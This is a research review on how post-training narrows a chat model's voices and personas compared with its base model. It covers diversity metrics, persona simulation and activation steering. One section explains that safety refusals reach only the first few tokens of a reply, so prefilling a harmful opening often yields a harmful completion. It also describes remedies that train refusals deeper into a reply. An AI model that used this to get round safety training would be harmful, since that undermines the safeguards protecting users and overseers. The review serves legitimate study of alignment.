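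| | Perplexity on human text, base | Perplexity on human text, chat | MAUVE, base | MAUVE, chat | Vendi, base | Vendi, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 23.2 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 10.7 | 13.4 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.9 | 32.2 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 13.3 | 86.0 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 6.3 | 3.3 |

On Reddit, the four base models perform almost identically, but the chat models differ widely. Mistral got only a little worse after post-training, while Qwen3's perplexity on human comments rose more than sixfold. The other collections include some exceptions, such as the restaurant dialogues, where both Qwen2.5 chat models scored slightly higher on MAUVE than their base models. People booking a table don't vary that much, so an assistant's voice may be less of a handicap there.

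The numbers don't isolate the effect of the weights, because the two kinds of model got different prompts. The researchers gave base models the bare transcript to continue, ending with the next speaker's label. They gave chat models the usual chat format, with an instruction to simulate the user and output only the next utterance. In the fiction study by Li and colleagues, an instruction alone made the base model's style much less varied, and something similar could account for part of the gap here. The chat format also makes the perplexity scores harder to interpret, because a chat model is trained to predict an assistant's reply after an instruction, but the researchers score it on a Reddit comment.

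I expect the confound to explain some of the difference in variety but not most of the difference in perplexity, though the table doesn't show whether this is right.

Sorensen and colleagues let their chat models use the plain format whenever it worked better, and the models still fell behind.

### Following a description

Chat models should be good at playing a character from a description, since post-training rewards doing what the prompt asks. Sorensen and colleagues report that scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions that a program can check, rose from 0.44 to 0.81 for Gemma and from 0.30 to 0.79 for Llama. IFEval doesn't test role-play, but a model must follow instructions to reliably play a character that someone has only described.

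Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* They gave models a short statement about a person, a situation and a choice between answers A and B, then changed one attribute of the person. The attribute's effect is the resulting change in z = log p(A) − log p(B), which measures the model's preference for A over B. They did this for 57 attributes, such as gender and risk tolerance, in seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Base and trained models received the same template, so the prompt confound doesn't arise.

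After training, the average effect was between 0.76 and 4.96 times as strong as in the base model. Suppose a base model gives the bold option a probability of 60 per cent for a risk-taker and 40 per cent for a cautious person. If the probabilities stay symmetrical, multiplying the effect by 4.96 moves them to about 88 and 12 per cent, while multiplying it by 0.76 moves them to about 58 and 42 per cent.

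The effects generally kept their direction. Multiplying the base model's effects by a single number for each model removed between 64 and 79 per cent of the squared error from predicting no effect. So much of what the base model had learned about how different people answer remains, mostly in stronger form. But training did not change every effect by the same factor. In Olmo 3, SFT strengthened 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. Allowing a separate multiplier for each combination significantly improved predictions on new questions in Olmo 3 and Qwen2.5, by 3.1 and 1.3 percentage points.

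SFT seems to do more of this rearranging than preference training (DPO). In three models with intermediate checkpoints, multiplying all the effects by a single number left 63 to 97 per cent of the error that came from assuming no change during SFT, but only 22 to 31 per cent during DPO. Small changes are easier to approximate this way, but the contrast was still clear in Olmo 3, where the two stages changed the effects by similar amounts.

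A model can respond more strongly to a description without portraying the person more accurately. If post-training made a model more confident about everything, multiplying all its log odds by five, every persona effect would become five times as strong, but the model wouldn't understand anybody better. It would also give very low probabilities to many real people's answers, as the chat version of Gemma did on the World Values Survey. Zhou and colleagues found signs of this when they compared models with human survey data. The trained model always responded more strongly to the description, but it could match real answers less well. Adjusting the temperature, which flattens or sharpens all the probabilities together, removed most of this disadvantage, but it couldn't correct the mistakes about how groups rank relative to one another.

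### Obeying the role without the voice

A trip-planning task in DialOp shows how a model can follow a description closely and still sound unlike a person. Kang and colleagues gave the simulated user a private list of preferences, including outdoor seating because of COVID. When the other speaker opened by asking how the user was, the real person and the base model both answered that they were fine. The chat model wrote that it was good, was in town for the day, was looking for recommendations and would prefer somewhere COVID-friendly with outdoor seating.

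That reply is consistent with the role, but people don't usually list their requirements when asked "how are you". Across models, the chat versions expressed an average of 2.8 to 6.6 of the listed preferences per utterance, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for the base models and 0.9 for humans. Part of the difference arises because the chat models tended to copy the list's wording, while the base models paraphrased it, which made their preferences harder for the annotating model to detect.

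Newer and larger chat models have the same problem. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), Mehri, Laban and colleagues tested 24 user simulators, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each simulator received the goal of a real WildChat user and held a new conversation with an assistant. Another model described the behavior of the real and simulated users, and the researchers clustered these descriptions to compare the two groups. On their scale, where 0 means identical distributions, two sets of real users differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. Among the general-purpose models, Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to real users, differing by 0.246 on coding and 0.466 on writing.

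The simulators were relatively good at making the kinds of requests that real users make and at supplying background. They were worse at matching users' communication style and the mix of questions, answers and acknowledgements in a conversation. The comparison doesn't include base models for most of the 24 simulators, so the gap can't all be attributed to post-training. In a preliminary test on writing, however, the base version of Qwen3.5 4B came closer to real users than the post-trained version.

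In the speaker-mixture formula, a description determines which speakers are eligible. A model can get better at excluding the ineligible ones while putting nearly all the remaining probability on a single way of speaking. Kang and colleagues point out that a few traits leave an enormous number of people eligible. "A temperance campaigner of the 1890s" could be furious, pious, funny or tired. If a base model is asked for a hundred of her letters, most of them might turn into something else, such as a catalogue of hymn books, but the rest could come from many different campaigners. A chat model might produce a hundred letters against drink that all sound like the same campaigner.

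Sorensen and colleagues measured this trade-off on 22 tasks with many correct outputs, sampling 100 outputs from each model. Given only a description, the chat models produced valid outputs more than 70 per cent of the time, and the base models fewer than 20 per cent. But the chat models repeated themselves so much that they averaged only 11.7 different valid outputs, compared with 5.8 for the base models. With three examples instead of a description, the base models averaged 37.2 and the chat models 21.5. Adding the description to the examples raised the base models' average to 44.2 but made no difference to the chat models'.

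### Borrowing the base model, or retraining

One could also use the base model for its range of voices and the chat model to judge what is wanted. In what Kang and colleagues call tandem models, the base model writes several candidate utterances and a chat model picks one, which it isn't allowed to change. On Reddit, the MAUVE score was 0.93 when Mistral Small's base model wrote the candidates and Qwen3 14B chose among them, and 0.73 when Qwen3's chat model also wrote the candidates.

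This is a sensible way to build a simulator, but it doesn't recover any characters in the chat model. The results could still be evidence of suppression, because a chat model that suppresses a character should be able to recognise that character's words even if it rarely produces them. The Reddit scores don't test this. Mistral's base model scored 0.97 on its own, so picking candidates at random would have done at least as well. On the restaurant dialogues, Qwen3's choices raised Mistral's score from 0.67 to 0.87 but lowered the score of Qwen3's own base model from 0.71 to 0.40, so it is hard to tell whether they support suppression.

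Spectrum Tuning, the training method that Sorensen and colleagues propose, changes the weights instead. They take 38,800 sequences from the training part of their suite. Each sequence has a description followed by examples in random order, and the model is trained to predict only the outputs. The model has only the description when it predicts the first output, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits, and then updating on the examples as it predicts later outputs. The test tasks come from separate data sources.

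The main Spectrum-tuned models start from base weights (apart from the entries for two or three formatting tokens, which come from the chat model). Their success therefore shows that post-training needn't narrow a model, not that the narrowing is reversible. But Sorensen and colleagues also ran the same training from chat weights, as one of several variations on the method, and that run bears directly on recovery. The averages over the three model families were:

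| | Base | Chat | Tuned from base | Tuned from chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on fixed answers (tuned from base = 1) | 1.19 | 2.62 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Loss on free text (tuned from base = 1) | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Divergence from the target distribution of answers | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Different valid outputs, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 | 33.4 |
| Different valid outputs, three examples | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 | 42.0 |
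| Different valid outputs, examples and description | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 | 45.2 |

The chat models had higher loss on free text than the base models and diverged more from the target distributions, most of which record how groups of people answered. Training from the chat weights removed about five-sixths of the extra loss and all of the extra divergence. The trained models also produced at least as many different valid outputs as the base models. At least on these tasks, most of the lost steerability can therefore be recovered with at most about 40 million tokens of training.

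That is very little text for teaching a network about the world's people from scratch, and the models can't have memorised the answers because the test data came from separate sources. Both facts support suppression. However, the training set includes thousands of sequences in which one person answers opinion questions, which should help a model predict someone else's answers to the World Values Survey. The training may have retaught the general skill of adapting to a person, while the knowledge about people stayed in place. Comparing how much data base and chat weights each need would help separate these explanations, but Sorensen and colleagues tried a smaller training set only from base weights. The remaining 5 per cent of extra loss on free text could be lasting damage or could disappear with a little more training.

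## Asking a chat model for several answers, or changing its format

A prompt can make a chat model's output more varied without giving examples or describing a character. It can ask for several answers at once, or drop the formatting that surrounded every message in post-training. Neither change supplies the missing answers, so any that reappear were already in the network. So far, the evidence is mostly for more varied content, such as different plots and jokes, and much less for different voices.

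### Five answers instead of one

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking a model for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee, instead of one answer. A variant asks only for answers with a probability below 10 per cent, which favours unusual ones.

In one of their examples, the model has to write a short story starting with "Without a goodbye". Prompted directly, it wrote three stories about a woman called Elara who vanishes, leaving her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote about an email from a departing friend, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables. These three plots are very different, but the stories are all written in the same solemn, metaphor-heavy prose.

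Zhang and colleagues also have a theory of why chat models repeat themselves. In the ideal case of reward training, replies that earn equal reward keep the proportions they had in the base model. But if human raters prefer familiar-sounding text, typical replies earn more reward even when they are no better. Zhang and colleagues model this as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α·log p_base(y|x),

where α is the strength of the preference. If β is the weight of the KL penalty, the ideal chat model becomes

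p(y|x) ∝ p_base(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Suppose two replies are equally good and the base model gives them probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent. At γ = 5, the odds rise from 4:1 to 1,024:1, and the rarer reply falls to about 0.1 per cent. The rarer reply is still only suppressed, since taking the fifth root of both probabilities and rescaling them restores the original 80 and 20.

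Their evidence for the bias comes from 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had scored as equally correct. Replies with a higher probability under a base model tended to be rated more helpful (α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model). But equally correct replies can still differ in quality, so the raters may partly have been rewarding clearer writing.

On this theory, a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, but a model asked for five jokes with their probabilities gives a varied set, because that is the most typical response to such a request. In creative writing, the method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over direct prompting, where each call asks for a single poem, story or joke. Diversity was measured as the average distance in meaning between outputs.

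A plain request for a list is a tougher baseline for Verbalized Sampling than direct prompting is. Human judges rated the diversity of pairs of outputs from 1 to 4. For jokes, direct prompting scored 1.83, a plain list 2.93 and Verbalized Sampling 3.01, so nearly all the improvement came from asking for more than one joke. Asking for probabilities as well seems to matter more for poems (1.90, 2.07 and 2.39) and stories (2.74, 2.76 and 3.06). *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that Verbalized Sampling has no advantage over a plain list on simple questions with many answers. With up to 100 answers allowed, the plain request reached 92.4 per cent coverage with Llama 8B and 92.8 per cent with GPT-4o, compared with 89.3 and 77.6 per cent for the original Verbalized Sampling prompt.

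The experiment most relevant to recovery uses the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, which has public checkpoints and a matched base model. The base model's poems scored 45.4 per cent for diversity. Direct prompting gave 20.8 per cent after SFT and 10.8 after DPO, while Verbalized Sampling stayed at around 30 throughout. After DPO, Verbalized Sampling kept 66.8 per cent of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8 per cent for direct prompting. So a prompt can still recover most of the diversity that DPO removed from single answers, and the remaining loss seems to have happened during SFT. That fits the theory, which covers reward training but not SFT.

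The 66.8 per cent probably overstates the recovery, because the five poems in a list aren't independent. A model that always writes the same poem first has to write a different one second. The list shows that the model can write other poems, but not how readily it would write them without being asked for several.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test closer to playing a character, in which models played a person being persuaded to donate to charity, using the personas of real participants. At each turn, the model wrote several possible replies and a program picked one. The resulting donations were closer to the human distribution than with direct prompting, and GPT-4.1 matched a smaller model fine-tuned on the human replies. But the models' wording was still more complex than that of real people.

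### Knowing the spread of opinion and producing it

Asking for answers with probabilities requires a chat model to estimate how common each answer is as well as write it. A chat model can be capable of making these estimates even when its direct answers don't reflect them. When Zhang and colleagues directly asked for the name of a US state, the answers were repeatedly California and Texas. Yet the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet gave for the 50 states, averaged over ten trials, had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from how often the states appear in a public pretraining corpus.

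In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested the two abilities separately on 59 economics questions from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey of Americans. For estimation, they asked each model what percentage of people would choose each of four options. For emulation, the model answered each question 100 times as a participant, in its own words and without seeing the options, and another model then assigned the answers to the options. They did this for the general population and for six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants.

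The table shows the average error, measured by how many places along the ordered options the answers would have to move to match the human distribution:

| | Estimation, base | Estimation, chat | Emulation, base | Emulation, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.492 | 0.422 | 0.457 | 0.703 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.605 | 0.603 | 0.415 | 0.573 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.460 | 0.347 | 0.443 | 0.643 |

The chat models described opinion better than the base models in two of the three pairs and about equally well in the third, but the base models were clearly better at emulating it. Splitting the answers equally among the four options, which requires no knowledge of people, would have given an error of 0.582. Two of the chat models did worse than that at emulation.

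The chat models' answers were also far more alike. The fraction of two-word sequences they shared was 8 to 14 times as large as for the base models' answers, even though the researchers sampled the chat models at a high temperature to encourage variety. The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70 per cent of their real size, while the chat models roughly doubled them. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that chat models often respond more strongly to a description of a person.

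The prompts differed here too, since the base models continued an interview transcript while the chat models were told to simulate a participant. The comparison also leaves out the 13 to 21 per cent of base-model answers that were unusable. Both could affect the size of the gap, but the chat models' good estimates are hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training erases a network's information about people's opinions.

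Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that the chat model answers as the assistant playing a respondent, so the same character shapes every respondent's answers. They acknowledge a simpler explanation, that post-training just makes outputs less random, and their results don't distinguish the two. Even a model that gives the correct percentage of temperance campaigners who wanted pubs shut on Sundays could be unable to write like any of them.

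### Removing the chat template

A chat template is the fixed layout that surrounds each message in post-training, with markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. If the model has learned to act as the assistant mainly when it sees that layout, removing it should make other behaviour more likely. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five chat models the same instructions with the full template and as bare text, on nine tasks. The bare instructions produced more varied output in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. On one set of short stories, the average distance in meaning between Llama 3 8B's continuations rose from 0.19 with the template to 0.38 without it.

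Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones helped only a little, and even plain labels for the user and assistant kept variety low. Asking the model to be creative while keeping the template also did little to make stories more diverse. In a smaller Llama model, this request raised diversity on one collection of story prompts from 0.33 to 0.34, while removing the template raised it to 0.48.

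The main comparison doesn't include base models, so it can't show how much of the lost diversity returned. However, Yun and colleagues also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama themselves and compared it with its base model on standard tests:

| | Base model | Fine-tuned, with template | Fine-tuned, without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade-school maths | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
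| Factual questions | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Without its template, the fine-tuned model scored close to the base model on all three. The factual questions are the strongest evidence for suppression, because fine-tuning had made the model worse at them and removing the template reversed nearly all of that decline. However, these results concern skills rather than voices, and they come from a small model that had only had SFT.

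Changing the training format suggests that familiarity with a format helps trigger the narrowing. When Yun and colleagues fine-tuned the model on bare instructions, a bare prompt became the familiar format. They describe the resulting diversity as on a par with that of the template-trained model given a bare prompt, but on two of the three story tasks, most of the advantage over the full template disappeared. On one of these, diversity was 0.36 with the template, 0.47 when the template-trained model received a bare prompt, and 0.40 when the model had trained on bare instructions.

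On a standard set of user requests, a reward model scored replies written with the template higher than replies written without it. Some of the variety gained by removing the template may therefore come from text that drifts away from the task, which would raise a diversity score without recovering any character's voice.

### What Olmo 3 loses, and two attempts to restore it

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their study of Olmo 3 that the collapse in diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", which seems to contradict the claim that a prompt can unlock diversity. They tested 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, sampling 16 replies to each prompt and measuring how much the replies differed in meaning. On average, the final reasoning model kept 38 per cent of the base model's diversity, and the final instruct model, which answers without visible reasoning,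 kept 34 per cent.

Some of this is no loss, because wrong answers also count as variety. On one set of coding problems, less than 10 per cent of the narrowing remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct programs. That excuse doesn't work for stories or contested topics, where there is no single right answer and the fall was as large as anywhere:

| | Contested topics | Stories | Summaries of Reddit posts |
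|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.408 | 0.540 | 0.353 |
| Reasoning model, after SFT | 0.100 | 0.240 | 0.168 |
| Instruct model, after SFT | 0.141 | 0.276 | 0.268 |
| Reasoning model, final | 0.091 | 0.199 | 0.161 |
| Reasoning model, final, reasoning off | 0.102 | 0.245 | 0.323 |

To test whether visible reasoning was causing the collapse, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning block so that the model answered directly. Averaged over the 15 tasks, this raised diversity only from 0.12 to 0.14, compared with the base model's 0.32. They report that it restored diversity on no task, but their detailed results show that diversity returned almost to the base level for summaries of Reddit posts. It also rose for summaries of news articles, but their quality fell sharply, so the variety may have come largely from bad summaries.

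Retraining had a larger effect. The instruct model starts from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint, which has already lost most of its diversity, and then trains on about 2.2 million examples from a broader set of sources. This recovered a median of 40 per cent of the lost diversity, but only about 12 per cent for stories and 13 per cent for contested topics, the tasks closest to character. Training on that many examples could have taught the model new variety rather than restored the base model's. Most of the recovered diversity was lost again in the later stages of training, especially DPO.

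The contradiction with Zhang and colleagues mostly disappears because the two studies measured different things. Karouzos and colleagues compared separate replies to the same ordinary request, while Zhang and colleagues let the model put several answers in one reply. A model that writes about Elara sixteen times out of sixteen, but produces five different plots when asked for five, would look collapsed in the first study and largely recovered in the second. Both findings would be correct, because training has changed what the model does by default, but a different request can still produce some of the alternatives.

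Karouzos and colleagues show that turning off the reasoning isn't enough, but they didn't test requests for several answers or remove the chat template, so their conclusion about inference time is broader than their evidence. "Unlocking" is also too strong a word for Verbalized Sampling, which leaves the replies to the ordinary request as narrow as before. Neither study establishes which characters remain. Karouzos and colleagues warn that their scores can't be used to identify which perspectives have disappeared, and five plots can score high even if the same narrator tells them all.

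### Mixing in the base model

Another way to get varied output is to let the base model write part of it. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) switches between a base model and its chat version from word to word, to combine the variety of the first with the quality of the second. Ten replies by the base version of Llama 3 8B fell into an average of 8.13 groups with different meanings, compared with 2.58 for the chat version. But a reward model scored the quality of the base version's replies at 1.28, compared with 7.62 for the chat version's.

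One of their rules lets the base model choose the next word whenever its top choice has a low probability, since many continuations are plausible there. (Fei and colleagues did the opposite, using a chat model at those positions to improve the answers.) Other rules have the chat model choose punctuation or function words. The best combination improved diversity and quality jointly by 21.3 per cent over the strongest alternative that doesn't require training.

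Like the tandem models, this method doesn't recover characters from the chat model, because the base model supplies the words at which the replies diverge. If post-training had erased every character except the assistant from the chat model, the base model would still supply those words. The same objection applies to averaging the two models' predictions. A fairer test of the chat model would have the base model write only the first few words and the chat model write the rest.

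## How deep into a reply safety training reaches

If post-training mainly affects the first few words of a reply, a chat model that has written those words in another character's voice should continue much as its base model would. Researchers have tested this idea in detail for one behaviour, refusing harmful requests. In two chat models from 2023 and 2024, safety training did mostly change the opening of the reply, which is consistent with suppression of the refused content. Other training methods affect the reply far beyond its opening. We can infer little about characters from either result, because a character's voice runs through every sentence, whereas a model can settle a refusal in a few words.

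### The first words of a refusal

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call safety training shallow if it changes a base model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of a reply. They noticed that refusals usually start with the same few words. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2 7B Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 per cent of the time, and the chat version of Gemma 7B opened with "I am unable" 96.7 per cent of the time.

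Base models already know how to finish such a refusal. When Qi and colleagues supplied the opening words and let the base models write the rest, GPT-4 judged far fewer of the replies harmful:

| Opening words supplied | Harmful replies, Llama 2 7B base | Harmful replies, Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

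So safety training could achieve most of its effect just by making these openings likely. To test whether it had, Qi and colleagues paired the 330 instructions with harmful answers written by another model. They computed the KL divergence between the chat and base models' predictions at each token of those answers. In both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

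This is more informative about suppression than Lin and colleagues' comparison, which used only the chat model's own replies. A chat model would almost never write these harmful answers, yet late in the answer it predicts the next word much as the base model does. Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which training cuts the probability of the first harmful token to zero but leaves the rest of the answer certain to follow that token. The whole answer then has zero probability. Real chat models are less extreme, but they refuse less often once a harmful reply is under way.

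Qi and colleagues blame the training data for the shallowness. People who write example answers for SFT don't start helping with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through, so the model has no such examples to learn from. In RLHF, a chat model that reliably opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening for the reward model to penalise.

Refusals also depend heavily on a small vocabulary. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, compared the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B on safe replies to harmful requests and picked the 50 tokens the chat model favoured most relative to the base model. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant". Raising the scores of all 50 tokens at every step reduced the share of harmful answers from 33.5 to 0.5 per cent. Raising random tokens instead gave 35.0 per cent. Some of the drop may be an artefact,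 since constantly favouring tokens like "I" and "cannot" could garble answers and so make them harmless.

### Training that reaches further

If the data cause the problem, different data should help. Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained Llama 2 7B Chat further on them. Half the time, the model learned to refuse immediately, and otherwise it learned to refuse after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, so the text switches abruptly to a refusal in a way that no human writer would produce. They also mixed in ordinary requests, paired with the original model's answers, to keep the rest of its behaviour stable.

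This made the model diverge much more from the base model on the later tokens of harmful answers. When a harmful reply was already under way, the rate of harmful completions fell from 42–57 per cent to 3–5 per cent. The quality of ordinary replies fell only slightly, with a judge preferring them to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5 per cent of the time, compared with 51.8 per cent before.

The effect weakens further into the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with this remedy refused only about 40 per cent of the time when the harmful reply was already 500 tokens long. Training had covered only 100 tokens, so the models seem to have learned to refuse over a longer stretch of the reply, but not at every point in it.

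In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) made safety training reach further into a reply by changing the order of the training examples. They used DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe replies, sorted from easy to hard. A pair counted as easy if the untrained model's answer was closer to the safe reply than to the unsafe one. Training had three stages, and the model produced by each stage became the reference for the next, so DPO penalised drift from that model instead of the original.

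To measure depth, they compared the log-probability of each token in 200 unsafe replies before and after training. Even ordinary DPO had an effect well past the opening of a reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average drop across three models was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum. These are natural logarithms, so a typical token became about 27 times less probable with ordinary DPO and about 8,100 times less probable with the curriculum.

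These figures aren't directly comparable with Qi and colleagues' results. They measure drops in the probability of particular tokens, whereas Qi and colleagues measured KL divergence. Kumar and colleagues also started from chat models whose refusals had been removed, not from base models. Changing the reference lets a model move further from its starting point, which may account for some of the increase. Unsafe content also remained reachable after training with the curriculum. When an unsafe reply was already under way, these models still completed it harmfully in 15 to 29 per cent of cases, compared with 34 to 60 per cent after ordinary DPO.

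In a third recipe, *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instructs a chat model to briefly assess what the user wants, then state whether it will comply or refuse, and only then answer. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for the right decision or, in another version, for a safe answer. With the same instructions given before and after this training, the divergence between the two models was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the answer. How deep safety training reaches therefore depends partly on where in the reply the model has to decide.

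### Refusing later in a reply

A chat model can keep writing a harmful reply even though its internal activity clearly marks the reply as harmful. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues inserted tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn at various points in a reply. They then trained a simple classifier on the hidden states there, which are the lists of numbers that a network computes at each token. The classifier distinguished harmful from harmless replies with over 99.5 per cent accuracy in several families of chat model, and flagged nearly all harmful replies at every depth tested, up to 2,500 tokens. Classifiers that used the hidden state of the last token written were less accurate.

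On its own, this is weak evidence that safety training reaches that far into a reply. A classifier trained on labelled examples can find information that the model doesn't use, and a base model probably also represents whether a text is about something dangerous.

Their other test is more convincing because it measures the model's behaviour. The chat version of Gemma 2 9B refused in 79 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the test set, when they inserted the start-of-turn tokens 500 tokens into a harmful reply, and in at most 1.3 per cent without those tokens. The model could still refuse, and the preceding text had only made refusal unlikely.

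Refusal therefore seems to depend more on the start of the assistant's turn than on the number of tokens since the request. Some of the assistant's behaviour seems tied to the layout of a conversation, as in Yun and colleagues' experiments with the chat template.

### Why the difference fades

The divergence also faded in Lin and colleagues' ordinary replies, probably because any language model can infer who is speaking from the text so far. That alone can bring two models' predictions together, so the fading doesn't show that the network is unchanged except in how it starts a reply.

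Suppose a base model assigns equal probability to the temperance campaigner and the assistant being the speaker, while the chat model assigns the campaigner a probability of only 1 in 1,000. If each word of her letter is twice as likely under the campaigner as under the assistant, the odds in her favour double with every word. After 20 words, they are about a million to one in the base model and about a thousand to one in the chat model. Both models now assign her a probability of at least about 99.9%, so they make nearly the same predictions if they can predict her writing equally well.

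Suppression would produce that pattern. But the divergence could also fade if training had erased all the chat model's information about temperance campaigners, because the model could infer the campaigner's vocabulary and grievances from the letter itself. By the twentieth sentence, it might predict her next word almost as well as the base model, even though it could not have written the first sentence. Low divergence at that point would show only that the chat model can still learn from context.

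Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, measured how much the preceding context helps a model predict the next token. They gave 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, to the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For both kinds of reply, the probability that the models gave to the actual next token rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off. These are base models, so the rise does not come from safety training.

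Lyu and colleagues explain why safety training concentrates on the opening of a reply. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example raises the score of the correct token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A token at p = 0.1 therefore gets a push 90 times as large as one at p = 0.99. Once a base model is nearly certain how a refusal continues, it learns almost nothing from the rest of the refusal.

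They prove a version of this for SFT and DPO, assuming that the later probabilities are close to 1 and the training steps are small enough. But they describe probabilities around 0.5 as already high for ordinary language, and at 0.5 the push is still half its maximum. So the argument explains why training has more effect at the start, but it doesn't guarantee that later predictions stay the same.

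The divergence fades in other kinds of training too. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports that a model trained with DPO diverges most from its reference model early in a reply. *Sparse but Critical* finds that after reinforcement learning on maths problems, the average divergence is highest near the start, falls through the middle and rises slightly at the end. In individual solutions, however, large differences are scattered throughout. The average can therefore look flat late in a reply even where training has changed some important choices.

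But context can't be the whole explanation, because Qi and colleagues' remedy greatly increased the divergence late in harmful answers even though the preceding text was the same. The original safety training could therefore have changed those later predictions more than it did. Low divergence late in a harmful answer is still some evidence that the refused content survived. That evidence would be stronger if the chat model's predictions came closer to its own base model's than the predictions of two separately trained base models come to each other over the same text.

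A lasting difference can also be misleading. Ma and colleagues found that their model's predictions differed from the original chat model's throughout the reply even before any training, when the weights were identical and only the instructions had changed.

### From a refusal to a voice

The harmful answers in Qi and colleagues' comparison came from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused, so they probably sound much like other assistant answers. The low divergence late in these answers suggests that a chat model can continue with forbidden content in a familiar voice, but it isn't evidence of whether the model can do so in an unfamiliar voice.

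Refusing is also closer to a single decision than staying in character is. When Ma and colleagues forced the decision line to "refuse", the answer that followed was safe every time, even before training. A letter in the temperance campaigner's voice has no such line, and the model can slip out of that voice at any sentence.

A small drop in the chance of keeping a character's voice from one sentence to the next has a large effect over a long reply. Suppose a base model has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the voice at each sentence, and so a 21 per cent chance of keeping it for 30 sentences. If post-training reduces the 95 per cent to 80, the chance of keeping it for 30 sentences falls to about 0.12 per cent. With 20 tokens per sentence and no other changes, the KL divergence while the voice lasts would average only 0.007 per token, which would be barely visible on a graph with a large peak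 at the start.

Supplying the campaigner's first sentence would help a chat model that only has trouble starting in her voice, but would do little for one that is pulled back towards the assistant's voice at every sentence. Both problems are compatible with suppression, because training could make her phrases less likely throughout the letter without erasing them. A shallow refusal, however, is evidence only for the problem with starting.

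Li and colleagues' fiction study is closer to a test of voice, since the chat models flattened the endings even when given most of a story. However, the story was part of the user's request, so each ending began a new assistant turn, where the assistant's habits may be strongest. The flatness could come from how the ending starts or from a tendency toward the chat model's usual style in every sentence. One could test which by having the base model write the first few sentences of the ending and measuring how quickly the chat model returns to its usual style.

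## Moving a chat model's internal state away from the assistant

Researchers can alter a model's activations, the hidden states in each layer, while it generates text, without changing the prompt or the weights. The usual method is activation steering: finding a direction in the activations that is associated with some behaviour and adding a multiple of it at every token.

If post-training only suppressed the base model's other characters, pushing a chat model's activations away from the assistant might bring them back. With this steering, the model's responses stop describing the speaker as an AI and start giving it a birthplace and career, which is evidence that characters other than the assistant survived. But many of the resulting characters are stock figures, and it isn't known whether they are as convincing or as varied as the base model's.

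### Mapping the roles

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) is the main work on this. They studied the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, using 275 roles that included a gamer, an oracle and a hive. For each role, they generated 1,200 answers by combining five system prompts with 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. A second language model judged whether each answer was fully in role, partly in role (still identifying as an AI) or not in role. The researchers then computed role vectors by averaging the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens of the in-role answers. They averaged full and partial role-play separately, which gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

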